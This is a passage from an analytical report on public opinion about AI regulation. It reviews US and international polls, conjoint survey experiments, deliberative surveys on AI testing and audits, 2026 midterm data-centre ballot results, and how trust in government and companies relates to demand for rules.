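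The poll suggests that voters oppose federal efforts to block state laws without replacing them, such as the failed 2025 moratorium. It doesn't resolve the dispute over the FRONTIER Act, because voters who chose "until Congress acts" may have wanted federal law either to replace state laws or only to set a minimum.

### Britain, Australia and elsewhere

Polls outside the United States also find majority support for regulation, but they mostly concern AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk.

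*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent said AI needed regulation. In Australia 77 percent did, and only 30 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. The results suggest that demand for AI rules extends beyond the United States, but they don't show what Britons or Australians think of audits for frontier developers, because respondents could have been thinking of chatbots, facial recognition or hiring software.

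### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was highest, at 78 percent, when the alternative was no regulation. Sixty-nine percent preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities, 68 percent preferred formal review like that for new drugs to a less strict approach, and 65 percent preferred required review to voluntary review. Support was lowest, at 59 percent, for national-security testing.

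The institute presents this range as evidence that support holds when the wording changes. That is partly right, since respondents favored oversight by at least five to two on every question. But the eight questions also described different policies. Someone who backs mandatory standards but opposes testing by national-security officials is responding to the policies rather than the wording.

The questions on data centres are a cleaner test because the institute changed only the alternative to a local ban. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent the data centre. When the data centre came with guardrails, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent the data centre. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, but also job protections such as worker retraining, which may explain some of the 19-point drop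 in support for the ban.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with AI itself. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but only 21 percent chose a ban on such systems when the alternative was mandatory standards. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation seem to have been rejecting the lack of rules. A campaigner for a pause and a company opposing one could each quote this survey accurately and give readers opposite impressions of public opinion.

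Such results are easy to misread, and the institute sometimes misreads them. It writes that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures must come from the question that offered an unregulated data centre as the alternative, because only 47 percent of all voters chose the regulated one over a ban. Respondents could prefer a regulated data centre to an unregulated one without accepting either near them.

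### Are the majorities real?

One good reason to distrust issue polls like these is that the sponsor often has a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute advocates AI regulation and wrote its own questions. It claims that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it found only 61 percent of Republicans in favour of government-led standards. It recruited respondents from online panels that people join voluntarily, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for differences between people who join such panels and those who don't.

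The institute replies that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and got similar results. This is modestly reassuring, but YouGov also relies on people who sign up, and repeating a question doesn't test whether its wording was slanted. Polls by organizations with other interests are better evidence. Fox News, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found that about 80 percent of respondents put safety or the public interest ahead of speed or innovation. Gallup's partner focuses on competition with China and had no obvious reason to want that answer. The sponsor probably affects details, such as how a ban or a guardrail is described, more than whether a majority exists.

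Another worry is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, particularly if they haven't thought about the subject. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from three agree-or-disagree statements, all presented without a counterargument. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 percent that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 percent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The off-switch statement included no definition of the term, which experts use for anything from cutting a data centre's power to revoking access to a model.

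Agreement with a statement can be weak evidence of what people would choose. Eighty-two percent agreed with the third statement, that companies should wait, yet only 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful systems when mandatory standards were available. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the statement was about systems "smarter than humans" and the ban was about systems "more powerful than today's". Still, a legislator would be wrong to take the 82 percent as a mandate for a moratorium. Mandatory standards also won the forced-choice questions, where a person who simply likes to agree has no obvious option to pick, so their support is not just a result of that tendency.

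Many people know little about the subject. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A third couldn't say whose interests the industry's proposed regulations served. Yet almost everyone had an opinion on mandatory disclosure when the results had no category for unsure respondents.

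Polls can show that voters want someone competent to check dangerous products, even if those voters don't understand the tests. Most people relate to medicines and lifts this way, and Gallup's respondents similarly chose independent experts over everyone else. But nobody should use a poll to answer design questions, such as whether the deadline for reporting an incident should be 72 hours or 15 days.

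The objection about drawbacks is harder to answer, because a rule is easy to support when the question leaves out what the respondent would lose. Quinnipiac and Gallup did mention slower development, and people still wanted the rules, but they may not have seen a slowdown as a drawback. In the same Quinnipiac poll, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Mentioning a slowdown may have made the rules more appealing to these respondents.

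Losing ground to China would be a more serious drawback for many Americans. Sixty-nine percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, and 79 percent of Gallup's wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Claims Journal notes that Quinnipiac's results don't show how people rank that goal against safety. Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed, but not against losing the lead. None of these questions covered higher prices. Surveys that give people the arguments on both sides come closer to testing what they would give up.

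### The 2026 midterms and how much voters care

Even sincere opinions about AI may have little political effect if voters care more about almost everything else. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of respondents named AI as their most important issue and 4 percent put it first or second, compared with 29 and 46 percent for cost of living. An October NBC News poll, cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), found that 3 percent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.

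AI also ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. The organization would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

In November, voters rated AI as more important than these rankings suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 people, about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).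 About half said the same of high prices, and a slim majority said it of government corruption. About nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. CBS also helped sponsor the AP poll, so these findings may not be independent.

Ranking questions let people name only one or two issues, so someone who cares a lot about AI may still name food prices instead. When asked to rate each issue separately, people can call everything a major factor, and many voters nearly did. In CBS News (2026), an overview of the same exit polls, roughly nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor. By that standard, the figure of over half for AI is not very high. AI has become a real concern for voters, but it does not decide many votes by itself.

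It is also unclear how much of the concern is about safety. CBS describes its question as being about AI data centres, whereas the AP story refers to AI. Data centres were the AI issue that candidates fought over. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's community rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September.

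Voters acted on that opposition. Reason counted 41 local ballot measures related to data centres, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions, and reported that the side against data centres won all but two. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reported 40 wins out of 41. Either result is stronger evidence than a poll, because a ballot measure has legal consequences, and suggests that the polls on data centres measured a real preference.

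The same researchers had surveyed 1,000 adults in August and asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. Twenty-eight percent of respondents raised the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby, and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Most of these complaints are unrelated to whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and a developer could pass every safety audit without addressing them. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more opposed to data centres, so the two attitudes are connected, but a vote against a data centre is still poor evidence of support for SB 53.

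There is disagreement over whether the issue won anyone an election. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Reason points out that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. Both findings are correlations, and voters in that election were also angry about prices and the president.

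Because voters give AI developers' safety duties low priority, legislators have considerable freedom over whether to impose them. Most voters would probably approve of an audit law, but few would punish a representative who let one fail in committee. Voters may still sincerely want these duties imposed, just as people may want planes inspected even though hardly anyone would name aircraft inspection as the country's most important issue.

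### Which answers concern the right to be obeyed

Most of the questions above measure what people favour, not whether they think anyone has a right to be obeyed. Verasight came closest to measuring that when it asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. In response, 49 percent said the government, 16 percent said the companies, and 35 percent were not sure.

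In the same survey, 80 percent supported giving the federal government the power to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. The 31-point difference is probably due to the word "found", which implies that somebody has already established the danger. If a Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the company would deny the danger, and the question would be whose judgment should prevail. The 80 percent is therefore a worse guide to how people would regard such an order than the 49 percent, which is still three in four of those who gave an opinion.

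Some other questions bear on legitimacy indirectly. The preemption question partly concerns which level of government is entitled to make the rules, and the Fox News and Gallup questions concern who should be responsible for them. Verasight also asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent said these were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9 percent said mainly to protect the public, and 15 percent said both equally. This suggests that people can hold a rule's origin against it. But a person could believe that lobbyists drafted a statute and still expect companies to obey it until Congress repeals it.

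To measure perceived legitimacy properly, a pollster would have to find people who dislike a rule and ask whether developers should obey it anyway. Ordinary polls include too few such people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the 8 percent who preferred no regulation to mandatory standards were about 80 people, and probably very few of them work for a company that the standards would bind.

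## Survey experiments and surveys that present both sides

A poll can show that people prefer one proposal to another without showing which part of it they like. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a government safety law to an industry plan for faster innovation. They may care about safety, or they may just distrust the industry. In a conjoint experiment, researchers build the proposals by picking each feature at random, then ask people to choose between pairs of them. The researchers attribute about half of the safety proposals to governments and the rest to companies, so if people choose safety proposals more often, the reason can't be that they think governments wrote them.

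### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

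People chose about 56 percent of the proposals aimed at safety and 44 percent of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered all three predictions before they saw the data. The safety gap was between 12 and 14 points in all three areas. The preference for governments over firms was less consistent, and people showed no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace.

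The ratings differed much less than the choices did. Proposals that aimed at safety scored only about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale than those that aimed at innovation. Even the least popular combination, national rules that firms write to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, above the neutral point of 4. People evidently preferred safety rules without rejecting the alternatives. Some of the favourable ratings may reflect politeness towards any proposal in a survey, since Chinese respondents rated everything higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute that difference to how people in different countries use rating scales.

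### What a 12-point gap means

The 56 percent is not the share of choices that went to safety over innovation, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. The survey software never paired identical proposals, so any given proposal could appear beside seven others, three with the same aim and four with the opposite one. When both proposals aimed at safety, one had to win and the other had to lose, which is a success rate of 50 percent. If p is the share that safety won when the aims differed, then:

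(3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × p) = 56.3%

This makes p about 61 percent, so safety won a direct choice between the two aims by about 61 to 39. If the software had drawn every feature independently, half of the pairs would have shared an aim and p would have been 62 or 63 percent. The same calculation gives governments only about 52.5 percent against firms, and international rules about the same against national ones.

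Those two narrow preferences do not look firm. People chose whichever proposal appeared first 55.8 percent of the time, so a proposal gained more from appearing first than from government backing. This order effect doesn't bias the results, because the features were equally common in both positions. The preference for government was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, which implies that it was close to zero at the start. If most people had firmly believed that only governments may regulate AI, the preference would probably have appeared in the first set.

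The safety preference is firmer, since it did not depend on the order of the questions, but it is smaller than polls suggest. Americans in the experiment favored safety by about 65 to 35, whereas Quinnipiac found 81 percent putting safety before innovation. One likely reason is that both options in the experiment were regulations, so choosing innovation did not mean choosing no rules. Inattention may also have reduced the measured preference, since about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

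The contrast is sharper on who should write the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Americans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. In the experiment, American respondents chose governments over firms by only about 52 to 48. They may have assumed that a "regulation" would bind companies whoever wrote it, which is not true of a voluntary commitment such as the White House accord. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the public would reject rules that industry helped write if those rules looked strict enough.

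### Differences between countries

The table shows how many points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. A minus sign means they preferred the second, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The last column applies the calculation above to each country's safety gap.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Safety's share in a direct choice |
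|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 61% |

Safety came first in every country, but in China and India the preference was weak enough to be due to chance. India's result is particularly uncertain because only 5 percent of the sample had little education, a far smaller share than in the population. To compensate, Lundgren and Tallberg counted some people's answers as much as 17 times. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries. But in China it is only roughly 51 to 49, which would have little political importance even if it were real.

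Chinese respondents cared far more about who would be in charge. They favoured governments over firms by the widest margin of any country and were the only ones to prefer national rules to international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. Americans had no clear preference on the level of regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that fast-growing economies put more weight on innovation, that people turn to private regulators where the state is weak, and that the two leading AI powers see less to gain from sharing control. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and seven countries are too few to test them. They would also have to explain why South Africa has a much larger safety gap than India, although its AI industry is far smaller.

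Respondents' preferences varied more with their view of AI than with their politics. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents gave similar answers. This suggests that support for safety rules could rise after a serious accident and fade if none occurred. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller, and the preference for government 8.6 points larger, among people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, and the group includes doctors and teachers as well as executives, so it is weak evidence of how AI developers see regulation.

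### Do governments ignore what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg also used their results to predict how often people would choose each of the eight possible combinations. The highest prediction was about 59 percent, for international safety rules written by governments, and the lowest was about 41 percent, for national innovation rules written by firms. They compare the first combination to the EU's AI Act and the second to the current American approach, and conclude that regulation in several major countries doesn't match what citizens want.

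This is convincing about the aim of regulation but less so about the rest. American respondents had no preference between national and international rules and only slightly preferred governments to firms, so nearly all of the American mismatch comes from the choice between safety and innovation. The description also fits the federal government better than the states, since California's SB 53, for instance, took effect the month after the survey.

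Lundgren and Tallberg add that rules that match public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance. They cite earlier research for this, and their own experiment did not test it. An AI developer might obey a rule more readily if it knew voters supported it, but a survey of the public can't establish that.

The proposals were also very general. A proposal to "strengthen people's safety" states a goal that any regulator would claim to pursue, and respondents were not told what the rules would require, what they would cost or who would pay. The experiment did not cover duties on the companies that train frontier models.

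### Which systems would people ban?

An earlier conjoint experiment did include economic costs. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China which of two algorithms the government should prohibit. Each person made five such choices. The descriptions of the algorithms varied in seven ways, including how likely the algorithm was to put people like the respondent out of work, how many jobs it would create, whether it discriminated, whether anyone could explain its decisions, and whether it collected data without consent.

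In Ehret's study, jobs and risks to safety or privacy both had strong effects, though their relative weight varied considerably by country. A survey that mentions only risks to safety or privacy therefore leaves out something people care about. But the study covered only jobs that the algorithm itself would destroy or create, and it did not ask people to accept higher prices or slower progress in return for a rule.

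Respondents had to ban one algorithm from each pair, so their choices can't show how many people want bans at all. The samples were small and came from websites where people sign up to take surveys or do small paid tasks. The Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men. The data are from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that people weigh economic and ethical concerns together when a survey allows it.

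### Hearing the arguments first

A survey can also prompt people to consider a rule's drawbacks by giving them its opponents' arguments. For the University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults completed a questionnaire of about 20 minutes. They read a briefing on AI's benefits and risks and judged how convincing they found a series of arguments before giving their verdict on a proposal. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text.

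The first proposal would require any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or pay for their medical treatment, to pass tests before going into general use. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would check the program for legal violations, security weaknesses and bias.

Respondents heard five arguments on each side. Supporters argued, for instance, that companies cut corners to beat their rivals to market, and that one untested program had falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Opponents argued that testing would hurt innovation and raise prices, that industry could develop tests faster, and that companies were already liable for the harm they caused. Majorities found every argument convincing, but the share was higher for the arguments in favour (77 to 84 percent) than for those against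 (59 to 69 percent). In the end, 79 percent supported the tests.

The most persuasive argument against testing, which 69 percent found convincing, was that federal officials would gain excessive power and could build their own political bias into the tests. This concerns the regulator's neutrality, which is one of the main sources of legitimacy in Tyler's theory. Most people who heard the argument still backed the tests, but its appeal suggests that a regulator found to be biased would lose support among people who like the rule itself.

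The survey's next proposal would let the government audit programs already in use, or hire independent third parties to do it, and require the owner to fix any problems. Seventy-eight percent were in favour. Respondents read no separate arguments about audits, although they had just read ten about testing. Seventy-four percent supported making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained such programs. Opponents had argued that this was like searching private property without a judge's approval. Two-thirds found that argument convincing, so many people must have supported the rule despite seeing a real objection about rights.

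These tests and audits, like the outside reviews described in ordinary polls, would be stricter than the yearly audits in SB 315. But the Maryland proposals covered programs that make decisions about individuals, and the tests and audits would check for bias and privacy problems, not for help with building a weapon or loss of human control. A frontier model that failed as a hiring tool could still be sold for every other use.

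The briefing may also have tilted the answers somewhat. Before presenting arguments for or against the tests, it compared them to those for new drugs, which most people consider sensible. Opponents replied that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs", but none of their five arguments was about losing ground to China. The survey's closest argument was that countries that refused to sign a treaty banning weapons that fire without human approval would gain an advantage. Sixty percent found this convincing, but 74 percent still favoured the treaty.

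### Has support changed?

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the same proposals to 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The Program for Public Consultation reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that overall support barely changed over the next year and a half. A third survey, in the program's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked similar questions in February 2026 without giving people any arguments first.

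| Proposal | Survey | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 2024, with arguments | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| | 2025, with arguments | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| | 2026, without arguments | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Government audits | 2024 | 77% | 74% | 82% |
| | 2025 | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| | 2026, without arguments | 74% | 73% | 77% |

Overall support held steady, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Republican support for both proposals rose by eight points between 2024 and 2025, while Democratic support fell by seven points for testing and four for audits. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and people may be more willing to let the government inspect companies when their own party is in power. However, Democratic support was again slightly higher than Republican support in 2026, when Trump was still in office. Some of the shift may also reflect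 who took part, because the 2024 survey covered registered voters rather than all adults and drew them from a different supplier. Independents were less supportive than supporters of either party, but 63 percent of them backed testing in 2025 and 65 percent backed audits.

Support was slightly lower in the survey without arguments. It should have been much higher if people supported these rules only because they had never heard the case against them. This is the best reason to think that the large majorities in ordinary polls would last through a public debate. It isn't proof, because the surveys were six months apart and the 2026 questions were shorter. A researcher could settle this by giving the arguments to a random half of a single sample. Organisers of deliberative polls go further and question the same people before and after they have met, heard experts and talked with one another.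 The Maryland respondents read alone and judged each proposal only once, so nobody can tell how many changed their minds.

In May and June 2026 the Maryland researchers put the short questions to another 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), support for audits ranged from 58 to 77 percent and support for testing from 71 to 85 percent. These results show that the national majorities don't depend on a few heavily Democratic states, which matters to legislators in close races. The researchers chose these policies because earlier surveys had found that both parties liked them, so the results can't show how often the parties agree about AI in general.

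The Maryland surveys came closest to frontier AI in their questions about international rules. In 2024, Kull and colleagues told people about the fear that highly capable, autonomous systems might escape human control, and added that other experts thought it exaggerated. Three-quarters then wanted the United States to work towards an international body with intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects. In 2026, when the survey presented no arguments, 77 percent favoured working towards a treaty on large-scale AI programs. The surveys never asked people to choose between national and international rules, so these results are consistent with the finding that Americans have no preference between the two. The 2026 question also didn't define "large-scale", so it can't show whether people would accept a compute threshold as the test.

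### Opposing a rule but tolerating it

Before giving their final answer in the 2025 survey, people also rated each proposal from 0, "not at all acceptable", to 10, "very acceptable", with 5 labelled "just tolerable". This is more useful than a simple question about support, because someone can oppose a rule and still tolerate it. The Program for Public Consultation found that 20 percent opposed testing, but only 15 percent rated it below 5. So at least 5 percent of the sample, or a quarter of the opponents, opposed testing but found it at least tolerable. By the same reasoning, about a third of those who opposed audits, and about a third of those who opposed giving the government training information, found the proposal they opposed at least tolerable.

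These groups are small, about 60 to 110 people for each proposal, but researchers studying legitimacy would need to question people like them. Some may think an elected government is entitled to make rules they dislike. Others may tolerate the rules only because they don't run an AI company and would never have to follow them.

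## How trust relates to the demand for enforceable rules

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want rules for them, but many also distrust the government that would have to enforce those rules. The public broadly supports AI regulation but trusts neither tech companies nor governments to implement it effectively on their own, according to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

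The United States is the clearest case of low trust in government alongside high demand for AI rules. Stanford's AI Index Report 2026, as cited by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, found that 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and below the global average of 54 percent. Yet 78 percent of American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. If both figures held for the same people, at least 47 percent (78 minus 31) would want binding standards without trusting the government to regulate AI.

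Americans are unusual in this. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew poll of 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the EU, the United States or China. The American combination of attitudes may still be coherent, since economists described something similar years before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI.

### How distrust could create demand for regulation

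In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer built a model in which people want regulation because they distrust one another, even though they know that officials are corrupt. It works roughly like this:

1. Parents decide whether to put effort into raising "civic" children, who will treat strangers honestly even when cheating pays.
2. Some of the children grow up to run businesses. The civic ones do no damage, but the uncivic ones harm other people, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods.
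3. The community decides whether to restrict who may open a business. Restrictions prevent harm, but the officials who apply them come from the same population, and the uncivic ones demand bribes.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why people may still want regulation even when it brings corruption. Let u be the share of people who are uncivic. Without regulation, bad businesses cost the average person $100 × u. Regulation prevents that loss but costs each person $15 in lost trade plus $40 × u in bribes. People are better off with regulation when 100u > 15 + 40u, or when u is above 25 percent.

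In a community where 20 percent of people are uncivic, bad businesses cost $20 and regulation would cost $23, so people leave businesses unregulated. Where half are uncivic, bad businesses cost $50 and regulation would cost $35, so people want regulation even though they know that half of their officials take bribes.

The model also explains why the two communities stay different. Parents have a reason to raise honest children if those children can later open a business without permission. Where officials expect bribes, honesty is a disadvantage and fewer parents teach it. Each community therefore ends up with the behaviour it expected, and regulation helps to keep trust low.

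The result depends on businesses and officials being equally untrustworthy, but people can judge AI companies and the government separately. If a share f of companies and a share g of officials are uncivic, regulation is worthwhile when 100f > 15 + 40g. Demand for rules therefore rises with distrust of companies and falls with distrust of officials, but the second effect is weaker because a bad official does less damage than a bad company. If half of the companies are uncivic, people should still want regulation as long as fewer than 87.5 percent of officials are uncivic. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would put the damage from a bad company far above $100, and might accept almost any regulator.

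### Evidence across countries, and doubts about the cause

Aghion and his co-authors measured trust with a World Values Survey question about whether most people can be trusted or one has to be careful. Countries with less trust had heavier regulation, including more steps for opening a business. Distrustful people were also more likely to want government control of the economy. When socialism ended, governments removed many controls in societies where trust was already low, and people there came to want more state intervention, as the economists' model predicts.

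This evidence doesn't show how much of the demand for regulation comes from distrust. In the model, regulation also lowers trust, so a correlation between the two combines both effects. Weak courts or a history of dictatorship could also cause both distrust of strangers and heavy regulation. Comparing people within one country removes national differences but not personal ones. For example, a worker whose employer cheated him may become both less trusting and more supportive of labour law. The post-socialist evidence has a similar weakness, since many people lost jobs and savings in the 1990s and may have wanted the state to resume a larger role because they were poor.

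Permits for opening a shop are also very different from safety audits. High-trust Scandinavian countries, for example, have strict environmental rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people who trusted their government more were more willing to accept environmental taxes and regulation. This fits the two-share version of the model, because those studies measured trust in the body that makes the rules rather than trust in strangers.

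### Trust and perceived risk among Americans

Bullock and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured support for two kinds of policy on scales from 1 to 7. The first was slowing AI development through government regulation or public campaigns. The second was banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

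Respondents rated their trust in governments, as one part of the AI system, at 3.1 out of 7 and their trust in companies at 3.4. So greater public trust in the government than in the industry can't explain the demand for restrictions.

The researchers then estimated how each attitude was related to support, holding the other attitudes and demographic differences constant. They ran the analysis both with and without perceived risk, which they measured by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. For example, 0.23 means that when trust in government is one standard deviation higher, support is 0.23 standard deviations higher.

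| Attitude | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05* |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

*Too small to distinguish from zero.

The associations mostly run in the direction the two-share version predicts. People who trust the government tend to want more restrictions, while people who trust AI companies tend to want fewer. But perceived risk is a much stronger predictor than either kind of trust. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk is associated with about three-quarters of a point more support for slowing AI on the seven-point scale, compared with a quarter of a point for trust in government.

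The relationship with trust in government is weaker than the table suggests. Bullock and colleagues measured trust by averaging answers to three questions, two of which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI or to enforce such regulation effectively. A person can believe the government is powerful without trusting it. When they used only the question about trust, the relationship fell to 0.08 for both kinds of policy, though it remained statistically significant.

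There is a further complication. Before any adjustment, people who trusted the government more were *less* likely to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. The sign changes because trust comes in a bundle. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and both of those attitudes go with less support for restrictions. Using the coefficients from the version with the single question and without perceived risk, and ignoring demographics, the correlation should be about:

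0.09 − (0.21 × 0.68) − (0.38 × 0.62) = −0.29

This is almost exactly the correlation in the data, and it largely explains why people want rules from a government they distrust. Many of them distrust everyone involved, and their distrust of AI and its makers affects what they want more than their distrust of government does. If two people trust the companies and the technology equally, the one who trusts the government more will be slightly more supportive of rules. But across the whole population, the people who most want AI slowed down are, on average, more suspicious of the government than everyone else.

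### How much of this is cause and effect?

Trust in companies was no longer related to opposition to bans once the analysis accounted for perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in the private sector may matter mainly because it affects how risky AI seems. That is plausible, but fear of AI may also reduce trust in the people who build it. Respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show which attitude came first.

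The coefficients for perceived risk may also be too high. Respondents answered the questions about risk and bans by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so someone who agrees with most statements would seem both worried about AI and keen to ban it. The scale for slowing AI included one statement against regulation, which should reduce this agreement bias. Its relationship with risk was weaker (0.49 compared with 0.59), as agreement bias would predict, though the difference could have other causes.

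The survey also did not cover audits, safety standards or incident reports. A ban on building AI smarter than humans is much more drastic than anything in SB 53, and people who trust AI companies might oppose the ban but accept audits.

### A different result in seven countries

Before their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked a milder question about how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI mainly as a risk again showed more support, scoring 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjustment for country, demographics and other attitudes.

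Trust made little difference to support for regulation. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than those with low confidence, and the difference for confidence in government was 0.12 points. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the margins of error, about 0.16 points, are small enough to rule out a substantial reduction in support from trust in technology firms in this sample. In a second analysis, which looked only at whether people agreed at all, those with high trust in firms had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference.

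The two surveys asked about different policies, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the American one. Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about slowing AI and banning some kinds of it, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation". A person who trusts Google and Microsoft can easily agree that it does, perhaps expecting those companies to cope comfortably with regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about general confidence in government and technology companies, while the American survey asked mostly about trust in their roles in AI. If the policies explain the difference, trust in companies would matter more as a rule becomes more restrictive. A survey could test this by asking the same people about a published safety plan, an outside audit and an order blocking a release.

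The relationship with risk is also nonlinear. People at the midpoint, who saw AI as neither mainly a risk nor mainly an opportunity, were the least supportive of regulation, 0.21 points below those who saw it as an opportunity. Some enthusiasts may want regulation because they expect it to make AI more useful or more widely accepted. People without much of an opinion may also have chosen the middle of every scale.

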